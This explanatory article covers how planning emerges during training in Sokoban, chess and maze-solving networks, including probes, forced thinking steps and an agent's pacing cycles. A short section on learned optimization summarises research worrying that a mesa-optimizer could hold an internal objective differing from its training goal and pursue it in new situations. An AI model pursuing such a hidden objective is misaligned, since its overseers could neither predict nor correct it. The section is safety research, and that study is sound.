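# How planning emerges during training in Sokoban, chess and maze-solving networks

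## Planning, search and the networks studied

A neural network that plays a game takes in the current position and outputs a move. Its designers can add a planning program that works through possible continuations before the system chooses a move, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, its system for chess, shogi and Go. Researchers have found that some networks that play without such a program still compute moves several steps ahead and use them to choose the current move. The best-studied case is a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward alone.

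Nobody programmed these networks to plan, so they must have learned to during training. Planning may have developed from simpler rules of thumb through small changes that each improved the network's play slightly. Or most of the mechanism may have had to be in place before any of it improved play, in which case one would expect performance to stay flat for a long time and then jump. Deciding between these two explanations requires some agreement on what planning is, and researchers in this field do not all use the word the same way.

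### Plans, planning, look-ahead and search

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from reward, most definitions of planning assume an explicit world model, a component that predicts the consequences of actions. A model-free agent has no built-in model or search, so by those definitions it cannot plan, whatever it computes internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore drop this requirement. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The agent can use any method of prediction, but it must do all of this when deciding how to act. An agent that uses a model only during training, to improve its learned responses, does not qualify.

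Six years earlier, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulates a planning process almost perfectly. They chose to measure behaviour rather than mechanism: how well an agent copes with unfamiliar positions, how little data it needs, and whether it does better with extra time to think. These tests are useful and easy to run, but an agent with enough good heuristics might also pass them, so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network.

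Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan causally if a simple model can read those actions off the network's internal state, and if editing that state changes the actions to match. To search, a network must also generate several plans, complete or partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. A network that held a single plan, extended it, found a fault and repaired it would arguably satisfy Bush and colleagues' three conditions without searching in this stricter sense. It is unsettled whether the Sokoban network searches. The 2024 study reports, with low confidence, no explicit search, while Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan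 Extension Kernels*, describe a search that runs from both ends of the route.

Look-ahead is a weaker notion than search, and the chess literature relies on it. A network looks ahead if it uses internal representations of future moves to choose its present move, even if it follows only one line of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts look-ahead with heuristics that depend only on the current position. A player using such a heuristic can favour a knight fork purely because of how the pieces stand, without working out the moves that follow.

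### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls and open floor. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stepping into a square that holds a box pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent wins by getting every box onto a target square. Because it cannot pull boxes, it cannot move a box out of a corner, so a single push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the failure becomes apparent.

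The following position distinguishes planning from an obvious heuristic. It is a simplified version of what Bush and colleagues call a Cutoff level. A is the agent, B is a box, T is a target and # is a wall.

```
########
#  #####
#  #####
#ABT BT#
#  #####
########
```

A rule such as "if a box is next to a target, push it on" sends the agent to the right. That push earns an immediate reward but makes the level unsolvable, because the box now blocks the only way into the corridor. The agent can only push it further in, so it can never give the far box its last push. To solve the level, the agent must first step underneath the near box and push it up, out of the way. (Pushing it down would also fail, since the agent could never get beneath it to bring it back.) The agent then walks into the corridor, pushes the far box onto its target, comes out again and returns the first box to the corridor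 mouth. The solution takes 17 moves, and the first reward comes on the sixth.

Levels of this design are hard even for a network that plans. At the end of training, Bush and colleagues' agent solved none of 200 Cutoff levels when it had to move immediately, but solved the vast majority when it first had some steps to compute without acting. But a slightly better rule of thumb, one that forbids plugging a corridor with an unfinished box inside, would solve the position above without planning, so a correct move in one level is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it.

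Sokoban with boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle. The boards in these experiments are small. When Taufeeque and colleagues ran A*, a standard hand-written search algorithm, on their levels, each level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes of processor time. A network that picks its move in a few passes can do far less computation.

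Nearly all the Sokoban results come from one collection of computer-generated levels, Boxoban, which Guez and colleagues released. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid whose outer ring is wall, which leaves 8 by 8 squares for play. The collection has three grades of difficulty:

| Set | How Guez and colleagues made it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Levels straight from the generator | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for testing |
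| Medium | Fresh levels that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for testing |
| Hard | Medium-type levels that a larger network, trained on both easier sets, failed to solve in ten attempts | 3,332 |

Difficulty is therefore relative to a particular family of networks, which later studies also examine. The network that filtered the medium set was small and had its memory wiped at every step, so a medium level is roughly one that a player can't solve if it can't build up a plan over several moves. This makes the medium set a sensible place to look for planning, but gains there will look larger than on a random sample of levels.

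Agents receive 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lose 1 for pushing a box off, and receive 10 for finishing the level. They also lose 0.01 points per step in the experiments of Guez and colleagues and of Bush and colleagues, and 0.1 per step in those of Taufeeque and colleagues.

### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

The main network in the Sokoban work is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues designed at DeepMind. They wanted a generic, high-capacity architecture with no structure borrowed from any planning algorithm. A DRC(D,N) has D recurrent layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. Each run is called a tick. DRC(3,3), the version most studies use, therefore performs nine layers of computation in sequence per move.

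An encoder made of a few convolutional layers first turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. A convolution applies the same small filter at every square, so the network processes a corridor in the top left corner the same way as one in the bottom right. Every recurrent layer then receives the encoded board at every tick.

Each recurrent layer is a ConvLSTM, a design that its inventors first used to forecast rainfall. It keeps a memory *c* and an output *h*, each with 32 numbers, or channels, for every square of the board. At layer *d* and tick *n* the layer updates them as follows:

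$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot \tanh(u), \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates *f*, *i* and *o* control how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on. The layer computes both the gates and the new content *u* from the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and its own output from the previous tick. The lowest layer has nothing below it, so it uses the top layer's output from the previous tick instead.

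The filters in these layers cover 3 by 3 squares, so information spreads by one square per layer, or nine squares per move in DRC(3,3). A shortcut that Guez and colleagues call pool-and-inject spreads it faster. After each tick, the network takes the mean and maximum of every channel over the entire board, mixes them linearly and feeds the result back to all squares. When the researchers removed this shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

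After the last tick, a small fully connected network takes the top layer's output and feeds two heads. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head estimates the reward still to come. Training raises the probability of moves that led to more reward than the value head had estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to less. The network never receives the rules of Sokoban, example solutions or a simulator to query.

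Two features of this design matter for later findings about it. First, the memory carries over from one move to the next, so a plan can survive and develop over several moves. The ticks continue even when the agent has to stand still, so five such thinking steps give DRC(3,3) fifteen extra ticks on the same board. Second, each square of the board has its own column of activations in every layer, so researchers know where to look for information about that square.

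The studies cover more than one trained network. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million environment steps, gave it a symbolic board instead of an image, and found that it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs on images for about 2 billion steps, and it solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Their network has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues had reported about 2 million, but some of their published counts contained typographical errors. The 2025 work on path channels analyzes the network trained by Taufeeque and colleagues.

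### Chess engines and maze solvers

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes its play as superhuman. It combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a hand-written procedure that builds a tree of continuations one line at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves that look promising or have seldom been tried. It adds a new position at the end of the line, scores it, and uses the score to update every move along the way. After many passes, AlphaZero plays the move the search has visited most. The network suggests moves and scores positions, and it is trained to predict which moves the search will select. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) measures when human chess concepts become readable at each of the network's layers during training.

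Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine with a similar design. Jenner and colleagues removed its tree search and studied only the policy network, which makes a single pass per position and is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word, so information about a move tends to be stored at the squares involved in that move. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's move separately.

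The maze-solving networks vary more. One is a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a reward in a maze. Others are transformers that output a path as a sequence of symbols, or recurrent networks that repeatedly refine an image of the solution. Taufeeque and colleagues observe that researchers studying these simpler settings have looked for representations of the maze more often than representations of the plan.

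### Checkpoints, probes and interventions

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved partway through training. Bush and colleagues saved one every million steps for the first 50 million steps, then tested each copy as a separate agent. Checkpoints provide the only direct evidence of when an ability appears, and only to within the interval between two copies. The AlphaZero concept study also has checkpoints, as does the part of Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 work that tracks solve rates. The dissection of the Sokoban network's weights and the look-ahead results for Leela concern finished networks, so they can show what training built but not the order in which it was built.

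To find out what a network represents, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts a chosen concept. One of Bush and colleagues' probes reads the 32 memory channels at a single square and predicts whether the next box to leave that square will go up, down, left or right, or whether no box will leave it. With five possible answers, the probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw board for comparison. If the probe on the activations does much better, the extra information must come from the network's computation.

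Even an accurate probe can pick up information that the network carries but never uses. Researchers therefore also use causal interventions, in which they edit the activations or weights and observe whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues add the probe's direction for, say, "right" to the activations at a square and watch where the agent then takes the box. Jenner and colleagues use activation patching, which takes an activation from a run on a slightly altered chess position and inserts it into a run on the original. If the preferred move changes sharply, the network's choice depends on information in that activation.

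### Learned optimization

Researchers study these small networks partly because of a theoretical worry about AI systems in general. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces also runs a search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the cap's designer did the searching.

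They worry that a mesa-optimizer's internal objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on. The two could agree throughout training but differ in new circumstances, where the network would use its intact planning ability to pursue the wrong goal. Knowing when such a search forms, and from what, might let developers predict or discourage it. How it forms is not obvious, because ordinary training proceeds by small local improvements and a half-built search may be of little use.

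Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, but they singled out chess and Go as games in which a network without hard-coded search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well. By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues were presenting the Sokoban DRC(3,3) as an actual mesa-optimizer. Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimizer must search as well as represent a plan.

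## The benefit of extra thinking steps across training in Sokoban

A hand-written search algorithm usually plays better with more time because it can examine more continuations. Guez and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned to plan should also improve with extra computation, even without new information about the puzzle. They found this improvement in fully trained DRC networks and took it as a sign of planning. Later researchers ran the same test on checkpoints from training, which shows roughly when the ability appears.

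### Forced thinking steps

The researchers force a fixed number of thinking steps at the start of a level by overriding the agent's actions, and then let it play normally. The planning effect is the resulting change in the solve rate. For *k* thinking steps and a network saved after *t* environment steps, it is

$$E_k(t) = S_k(t) - S_0(t)$$

where *S* is the share of levels the network solves.

Guez and colleagues trained five networks on unfiltered levels and tested each on the same 5,000 medium levels. The solve rate rose by about 5% when they gave the networks up to 10 thinking steps. A simpler recurrent network without the DRC's spatial layout did not improve. They concluded that the DRC had learned a strategy it refines through a series of identical steps, which they considered an essential property of a planning algorithm.

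Medium levels suit the test because a fully trained DRC(3,3) fails too few unfiltered levels for extra thinking steps to make much difference. Studies use from five to ten thinking steps, so their effect sizes are not strictly comparable.

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own finished DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised its solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Giving it more than 16 produced a slight drop. The net gain of 4.7 points combines changes in both directions:

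| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking | 6.87% |
| Solved only without thinking | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, more reward with thinking | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, equal reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, less reward with thinking | 5.26% |
| Solved neither way | 16.50% |

With extra thinking steps, the network therefore solved 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed 3% of those it would otherwise have solved. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Taufeeque and colleagues report in their 2025 work on path channels that moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan the same network chooses, for no apparent reason. But if extra thinking only changed the network's choices at random, about as many levels should have gone from solved to unsolved as from unsolved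 to solved. Instead, three times as many went from unsolved to solved.

Among the levels that the network solved both with and without extra thinking steps, thinking shortened the solution more often than it lengthened it. In one case, the agent wandered back and forth before touching a box when it had no thinking steps, but went straight to the right box when it had them. In another, thinking made the agent place its boxes in an awkward order and backtrack, so it finished later.

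The drop after 16 steps is harder to explain. The agent had no action for standing still during training, so a long run of identical observations is unfamiliar to it, and its memory may drift into states it never learned to use. The useful number of thinking steps also varies by level. The researchers replaced the network's output layers so that the agent could play on boards larger than those in training. On these boards, it solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, and it solved another only with at least 32.

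### Pushing the first box too soon

*Pacing Outside the Box* (Cundy, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the same research, describes the network as greedy by default and reports that without thinking steps it sometimes locks itself into an unsolvable position. To see how this happens, Taufeeque and colleagues selected the levels that the network solves with six thinking steps but fails with none, and recorded when each box reached a target. Without thinking, the network placed the first box about four steps too early, and much earlier than it does on an average level. With thinking, it placed the first three boxes much later, while the time for the fourth barely changed.

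One of the medium levels gives an example of such a mistake, involving three of its boxes, A, B and C. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right. It then blocks B's route while trying to push A to its target, which makes the level unsolvable. With six thinking steps, the agent pushes A to its target first, which leaves room for B and C.

These levels make up only about 7% of the medium set, and the researchers chose them because the network failed them when it moved immediately. The network solves more than three quarters of medium levels without forced thinking, including many where a hasty push is also a mistake, so "greedy by default" is too strong a description of the network in general.

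The simplest explanation for the benefit is that thinking steps delay the network's moves long enough for it to detect and avoid a push that would make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is only part of it, because even without forced thinking, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box and can compute throughout that time. They infer that the extra steps let it work out a more complete solution, which then changes what it does. Levels that need more thinking steps also tend to have longer optimal solutions, which supports this inference. But the number of thinking steps a level needs has little relation to the number of positions that A* must examine to solve it. If the network does search, it probably uses different heuristics from the A* solver.

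### How much thinking a corridor needs

Ordinary levels differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one needs more thinking than another. Bush and colleagues built a set of levels in which mainly one thing varies. These levels use the Cutoff layout, where pushing the near box onto the target at the mouth of the corridor cuts off the far box. The agent starts next to the near box.

They designed eight such levels, made a version of each for corridor lengths of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, and added rotated and reflected copies. They then gave their finished agent between zero and five thinking steps. The table shows how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels of each length, and how many ticks it had completed before its first move, which is three even with no thinking steps.

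| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(The paper's discussion of the results gives the second length as 4, but its description of the levels gives 6, which also fits the even spacing.)

The network needs one more thinking step for every four squares added to the corridor. Its filters could carry a signal nine squares in one step, so whatever travels along the corridor moves at a little under half the maximum speed. The network in the 2025 study also extends its plans more slowly than its filters would allow. On a 20-by-20 board, its plans reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

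Bush and colleagues used probes to follow the agent's planned route in some of the 14-square levels. At the end of the first thinking step, the agent still plans to step straight into the near box and push it onto the target. Over the next few steps, a route grows backward from the box at the far end toward the mouth of the corridor. When this route reaches the target at the mouth, the agent's planned first push changes to one that moves the near box out of the way. The agent failed every level they show when it had to move immediately, and solved every one after five thinking steps.

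These levels also help explain why the benefit of extra thinking steps is much smaller on ordinary ones. In these levels, the agent starts beside the box that it must not push onto the target, so it has almost no time to compute before the decisive move. In most levels, it has to walk to a box first, and its plan can develop on the way.

The corridor results are evidence against one explanation that doesn't involve planning. A recurrent network starts each level with no memory of the board, so it might just need a few steps to take in the position. But then the agent should need roughly the same number of steps for every corridor.

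A more elaborate heuristic could still produce the same results. Suppose the network marked every square that the agent must cross to reach an unfinished box, spreading the marks outward from that box, and had learned never to leave another box on a marked square. The marks would take longer to reach the mouth of a longer corridor, so the agent would need more thinking steps, even though it would not be comparing possible plans or predicting where each one leads. A higher solve rate with extra thinking steps is therefore not enough to prove that the network plans.

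The test can also miss planning. A network without memory starts over each time it processes the board, so extra thinking steps cannot help it, even if it computes a long plan in a single pass.

### The planning effect at successive checkpoints

All the results so far come from finished networks. To find out when the benefit appears, Taufeeque and colleagues compared eight thinking steps with none at checkpoints from a training run of 2.003 billion environment steps. Most of the planning effect appeared within the first 70 million steps, or 3.5% of the run. It grew a little more until about 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. (A figure caption in the paper describes the effect on hard levels as increasing, while the main text has it stabilizing. In neither account does it fall.)

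Extra thinking steps began to help similarly early in the network that Bush and colleagues trained separately. They gave each of its early checkpoints five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels, and the benefit emerged within the first 50 million steps of training.

Extra computation had become useful by these dates, but it may have done so earlier. A network shows a planning effect only if it can carry out a solution as well as find one. Early in training, a network might form parts of good plans but make too many mistakes pushing boxes to finish a level. It would then fail with or without thinking steps, and the effect would be close to zero.

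The network's solve rate without thinking steps follows a very different course:

| Environment steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The network still failed more than half of the medium levels after most of the planning effect, the benefit from forced thinking, had emerged. Its solve rate on those levels then rose by nearly 29 percentage points, and for most of that time the planning effect on them was shrinking. Growth in the planning effect therefore cannot explain the later progress.

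The effect of extra thinking steps can shrink without the network losing its ability to plan. The effect is the solve rate with extra steps minus the rate without them, so it falls whenever the rate without them rises faster. Because the effect declined only slowly while the rate without extra steps rose steeply, the rate with them must have risen almost as much. The effect could also decline if the network were forgetting how to use extra computation, but then we would expect the solve rate with extra steps to stagnate or fall.

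Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the benefit declines because later training gives the network better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, making it less short-sighted even without forced thinking steps. If so, those steps would increasingly duplicate computation that the network already does on its own.

The solve rates are consistent with this, but they fit two other explanations about as well. The network may have learned to plan faster, so that it no longer needs the extra ticks. Or its planning may not have changed, and it may have learned better rules of thumb for recognizing dangerous pushes.

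Part of the decline may have occurred because the improving network left fewer failures for thinking to fix. In the finished network, six thinking steps cut the number of failed medium levels by about 20%. At 100 million steps the network failed 52.1% of medium levels, so the same proportional cut would have been more than 10 percentage points. The effect could therefore have fallen from 10 points to under 5 even if thinking removed the same proportion of failures throughout. This explanation also fits the effect's decline on medium levels, where failures were becoming scarce, and its persistence on hard levels, where many remained.

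The best evidence for the authors' guess is that the finished network sometimes paces in a cycle before it pushes a box. Six forced thinking steps eliminate about 75% of the cycles in its first five moves. So by the end of training, the agent gets some extra computation by pacing, and forced thinking largely replaces that pacing. But the guess is about a change during training, and the finished network alone can't show whether that change happened. A direct test would compare checkpoints from 200 million and 2 billion training steps to see whether the later one paces more often on the medium levels that the earlier one could solve only with forced thinking.

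## How Sokoban agents pace to gain computation time

When Taufeeque and colleagues' fully trained DRC(3,3) agent paces, it walks in a cycle, returning to an earlier square without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, and the board is unchanged at the end of the cycle.

When the agent paces in a cycle, the level returns to its earlier state and only the network's memory has changed. At three ticks per move, a four-step cycle gives the network 12 ticks of computation during which the agent cannot make the level unsolvable. The agent might pace because those ticks are useful, or it might just be navigating badly.

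### When pacing pays

Suppose the agent has a chance *p* of finishing a level if it starts pushing boxes at once, and a chance *q* if it first paces for *N* steps. Counting only the completion reward and the cost of the extra steps, pacing pays when

$$10\,(q - p) > 0.1\,N$$

Each step of pacing must therefore raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

This sum leaves out two features of training. An agent that ruins a level keeps paying the step penalty until time runs out, so failure costs more than the lost 10 points. But training also discounts future reward by 3% per step, so pacing makes the completion reward worth less by delaying it. Let *R* with subscript *N* be the discounted return from solving the level after *N* steps of pacing, and *F* the discounted return from failing. Pacing then pays when

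$$q\,(R_N - F) > p\,(R_0 - F)$$

The median solution for the unfiltered training levels is 30 moves long. With a solution of that length and a time limit of 120 steps, solving at once is worth about 2.1 points, solving after four steps of pacing about 1.5, and failing about −3.2, excluding the rewards for individual boxes. The table shows the chance of success the agent needs after pacing to break even, both for a level it would solve 30% of the time without pacing and for one it would solve 76.6% of the time, the network's average on medium levels.

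| Steps of pacing | Needed if the chance was 30% | Needed if the chance was 76.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 36.1% | 92.3% |

Six forced thinking steps raise the solve rate on medium levels only to 81.3%. If pacing helps about as much as thinking, an agent that paced for six steps on every level would lose reward overall. Pacing can increase total reward only if the agent mostly does it on levels where it would probably fail and where more computation helps a lot. The network's hasty first pushes may also be a sensible compromise because, as Cundy and colleagues point out, solving fewer levels more quickly can yield more reward when each step is penalized.

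These sums describe what training rewards, but the network doesn't have to calculate anything like them. In their 2025 work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations representing the network's routes do not reflect the step penalty.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, give a general version of this condition. They model an agent that can choose a "thought action", which earns nothing and leaves the world alone but moves the agent from one internal state, τ, to another, τ′. A standard step of policy improvement selects a thought action in situation *s* only if

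$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') \;\geq\; r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s',\tau)\right] \quad \text{for every ordinary action } a$$

Here *v* is the expected discounted reward under the current policy, *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. In words, the agent must expect the new internal state to improve its later actions enough to make up for a one-step delay. Pacing is a less efficient thought action because it takes at least two moves, and each move reduces the agent's reward.

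One of their experiments also shows that ordinary movement can serve as a thought action. They pretrained an agent to walk to either of two corners of a small grid, then rewarded it for visiting both in order. Even with its thought actions disabled, the agent slowly learned the task. It learned to move down two or three times in a row, which tended to trigger its pretrained habit of heading for the lower corner.

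### Where cycles occur and what happens during them

Taufeeque and colleagues ran their fully trained network on the medium levels and found 13,702 cycles after merging those that overlapped. Their medium set contains 50,000 levels, so if they ran all of it, there was about one cycle for every four levels. Most cycles start within the first five steps, when the network has had little time to plan and still has many irreversible pushes to make.

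If the agent paces to improve its plan, its plan should be worse than usual when a cycle begins. To test this, the researchers compared a box-direction probe's predictions with the agent's later moves. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalizes both false predictions and missed moves. On hard levels, F1 was 51% where cycles started, compared with 68% at the same time steps in levels without a cycle. Such selective pacing is consistent with the incentive calculation. However, the levels were not matched for difficulty, so a confusing level could cause both the poor plan and the cycle.

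The plan then improves while the agent paces:

| Average change per step, hard levels | During cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan accuracy (F1) | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Plan length | +2.03 squares | +1.37 squares |

Plan accuracy improves faster during pacing, but it also starts lower, at 51% rather than 68%, which leaves more room to improve. In both cases, each step closes about 2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The simplest reading is that the network computes in the same way while pacing as at any other time. Pacing is still useful because the plan gets better before the agent commits to a push.

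Bush and colleagues found the same kind of improvement in their separately trained agent when they held it still. They gave it five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes and read its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan became more accurate in all three layers.

### Replacing cycles with thinking steps

Stronger evidence comes from forcing the network to think for six steps without moving, which reduced early cycles by 75%. This is consistent with the network pacing to gain computation time, since it should pace less when it gets that time anyway.

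Taufeeque and colleagues also intervened on individual cycles. Just before the agent began a cycle of *N* steps, they made it stand still for *N* steps instead, then compared its later moves with those it made after the real cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the two trajectories were identical for at least 30 steps. Since 30 moves is enough to solve a typical training level, the walking apparently contributed little in those cases. Some of the agreement may arise because many Sokoban positions have only one sensible continuation. Measuring how often two runs agree after an unrelated disturbance would help test this.

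Standing still is also an imperfect substitute for pacing. After a real cycle of *N* steps, the agent went the next *N* steps without another cycle 98.8% of the time. After *N* thinking steps, the figure was 82.4%, which Cundy and colleagues describe as 82% of cycles disappearing. In the other nearly 18% of cases, the agent began to pace even though it had just received the same number of ticks. Perhaps a frozen board is less useful to a network that always had to move during training, or perhaps the remaining cycles had nothing to do with computation.

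Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the DRC with a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, which they trained on the same puzzles for the same number of steps. The ResNet almost never walks in cycles. They infer that training was long enough to eliminate cycles that do serious harm, and probably also those that do moderate harm, so the DRC's cycles are unlikely to be just waste. The inference is sound for serious harm but weaker for moderate harm. A network without memory faces the same choice again when it returns to an earlier position, so it can get stuck there and lose the level. The DRC can walk out of a cycle, and it loses only a few tenths of a point on a short one. Training therefore discourages cycles much more strongly in the ResNet.

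### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

The original agent had no action for waiting, so Taufeeque and colleagues retrained DRC(3,3) with an additional no-op action, which leaves the agent where it is. They tried penalties of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.1 points for using it and trained for 800 million environment steps with three random seeds. If the agent walks in cycles to gain computation time, it should walk less when it can get the same time for a smaller penalty, whereas the penalty for waiting should matter little if the cycles come from poor navigation. The researchers conclude that training gives the network an incentive to pace.

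The 0.1 condition is a useful reference point because it barely changes what the agent can do. An agent next to a wall could always stand still by walking into it, with the full penalty for a step. When the penalty for waiting is lower, an agent can learn to wait simply because it loses fewer points that way. For example, if the agent has ruined a level with 80 steps left, walking around until time runs out loses 8 points, while waiting at 0.05 per step loses 4. Hanna and Corrado exclude this possibility from their theory by assuming that rewards are never negative.

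For the same reason, no-ops before the first push are better evidence of useful thinking than no-ops in general. The researchers excluded cycles after the agent had finished with its last box, because it may only be wandering in a level it has already lost. The retrained networks also differed in skill, with solve rates between about 60% and 70%, and a weaker agent may walk in cycles for reasons other than thinking.

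### Accidental cycles

Taufeeque and colleagues accept that some cycles are probably accidents. On medium levels, plan accuracy rises by an average of 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 points at comparable steps outside them, but the two distributions overlap. In some cycles, the plan improves less than it does on an ordinary step, so the agent would have gained at least as much by continuing with the level.

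In one level that the researchers built by hand, the agent walks in a cycle because it lacks a firm preference between two equally good routes to a box. The level has only that box, which is next to a target, so the agent has little to work out. It takes three steps along the right-hand route, turns round, returns to its starting square and goes left. When the researchers edited its activations on the first step to favour one of the routes, it followed that route without turning back.

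The number of cycles that count as accidents depends partly on how a cycle is defined. Cundy and colleagues count any sequence of moves that returns the whole environment to an earlier state, which includes aimless walking as well as useful delay. The agent can also repeat itself pointlessly while pushing boxes. In one training level, it puts a box on a target, removes it to make room for a second box, then removes the second to make room for the first, and so on indefinitely. The agent fails to coordinate two goals here, and more time does not help.

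A signal inside the network might distinguish deliberate pacing from accidental cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle, and it reached an F1 of only 31%, against 12.8% for always answering yes. They conclude that the network does not represent whether it is pacing. But they left the first five steps of every episode, when most cycles start, out of the probe's training data, so the probe may have learned mainly from later, less typical cycles.

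Pacing can still serve a purpose even if the network has no such signal. Training could have preserved a tendency to hesitate when no plan is strong enough, because agents that hesitated solved more levels. An individual cycle would then look like indecision, even though hesitating helped more than it hurt overall.

### When pacing appears in training

All the cycle counts above come from networks at the end of training. Neither the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues nor the summary by Cundy and colleagues reports how often the agent paces at successive checkpoints. The 2025 work by Taufeeque and colleagues uses the checkpoints to track the growth of certain weights, not the agent's behaviour. The point in training at which pacing appears has therefore not been measured.

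Pacing cannot help the agent until extra computation improves its play. Forced thinking steps become useful within roughly the first 70 million environment steps, so training probably began to reinforce pacing around then or later.

Hanna and Corrado's theory suggests that pacing might rise and then decline. In their simplest example, an agent in a row of ten squares starts with two internal states, one that makes it walk away from the goal and another that makes it walk toward it. After one round of policy improvement, it learns to switch to the better state before moving. After four rounds, it switches only when far from the goal, and after ten it never switches, because it makes the right move in either state. They prove that an optimal policy in their model never uses a step to think. In their grid experiment, thought actions fell during training from about 30% of all actions to about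 15% and then levelled off.

The Sokoban network still paces after 2 billion training steps, and it may never reach the point where thinking is useless. The proof assumes that the agent can learn the best response to each situation separately, but the DRC has to handle an enormous number of positions with limited weights and computation.

To track pacing across checkpoints, it would be better to count the cycles that disappear when the agent gets thinking steps than to count all cycles. An untrained agent moves almost at random and constantly retraces its steps, so the total would probably be highest at the start of training. Pacing may even have developed from this early wandering, without the agent having to discover it as a new strategy. Some accidental detours would have given the agent's memory time to develop before an irreversible push, and training could have kept those detours while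 removing the useless ones.

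## When plans become readable in Sokoban agents

Solve rates and cycles show that a DRC benefits from extra computation, but they don't show what that computation does. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read the agent's future route from its memory, first in the fully trained agent and then at 50 checkpoints from early in training.

### Two labels for every square

A DRC has a separate column of memory for each square of the board, so Bush and colleagues guessed that it would store its plan square by square. They gave every square two labels. *Agent approach direction* is the direction the agent will move when it next steps onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means the event will not happen again in the episode.

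In the small level below, the agent (A) pushes the box (B) two squares to the right, walks around below it and pushes it up two squares onto the target (T). The other two grids show the labels before the first move, where a dot means "never".

```
 Board       Box push    Agent approach
#######      #######      #######
#   T #      #.....#      #.....#
#     #      #...^.#      #...^.#
#AB   #      #.>>^.#      #.>>^.#
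#     #      #.....#      #..v>.#
#######      #######      #######
```

The labels change as the agent moves. After the first push, the box's starting square becomes "never" in both grids. The labels also leave out the order of events, and if the agent will cross a square twice, only the next crossing counts. Because the labels record what the agent went on to do, researchers can fill them in only after the episode ends.

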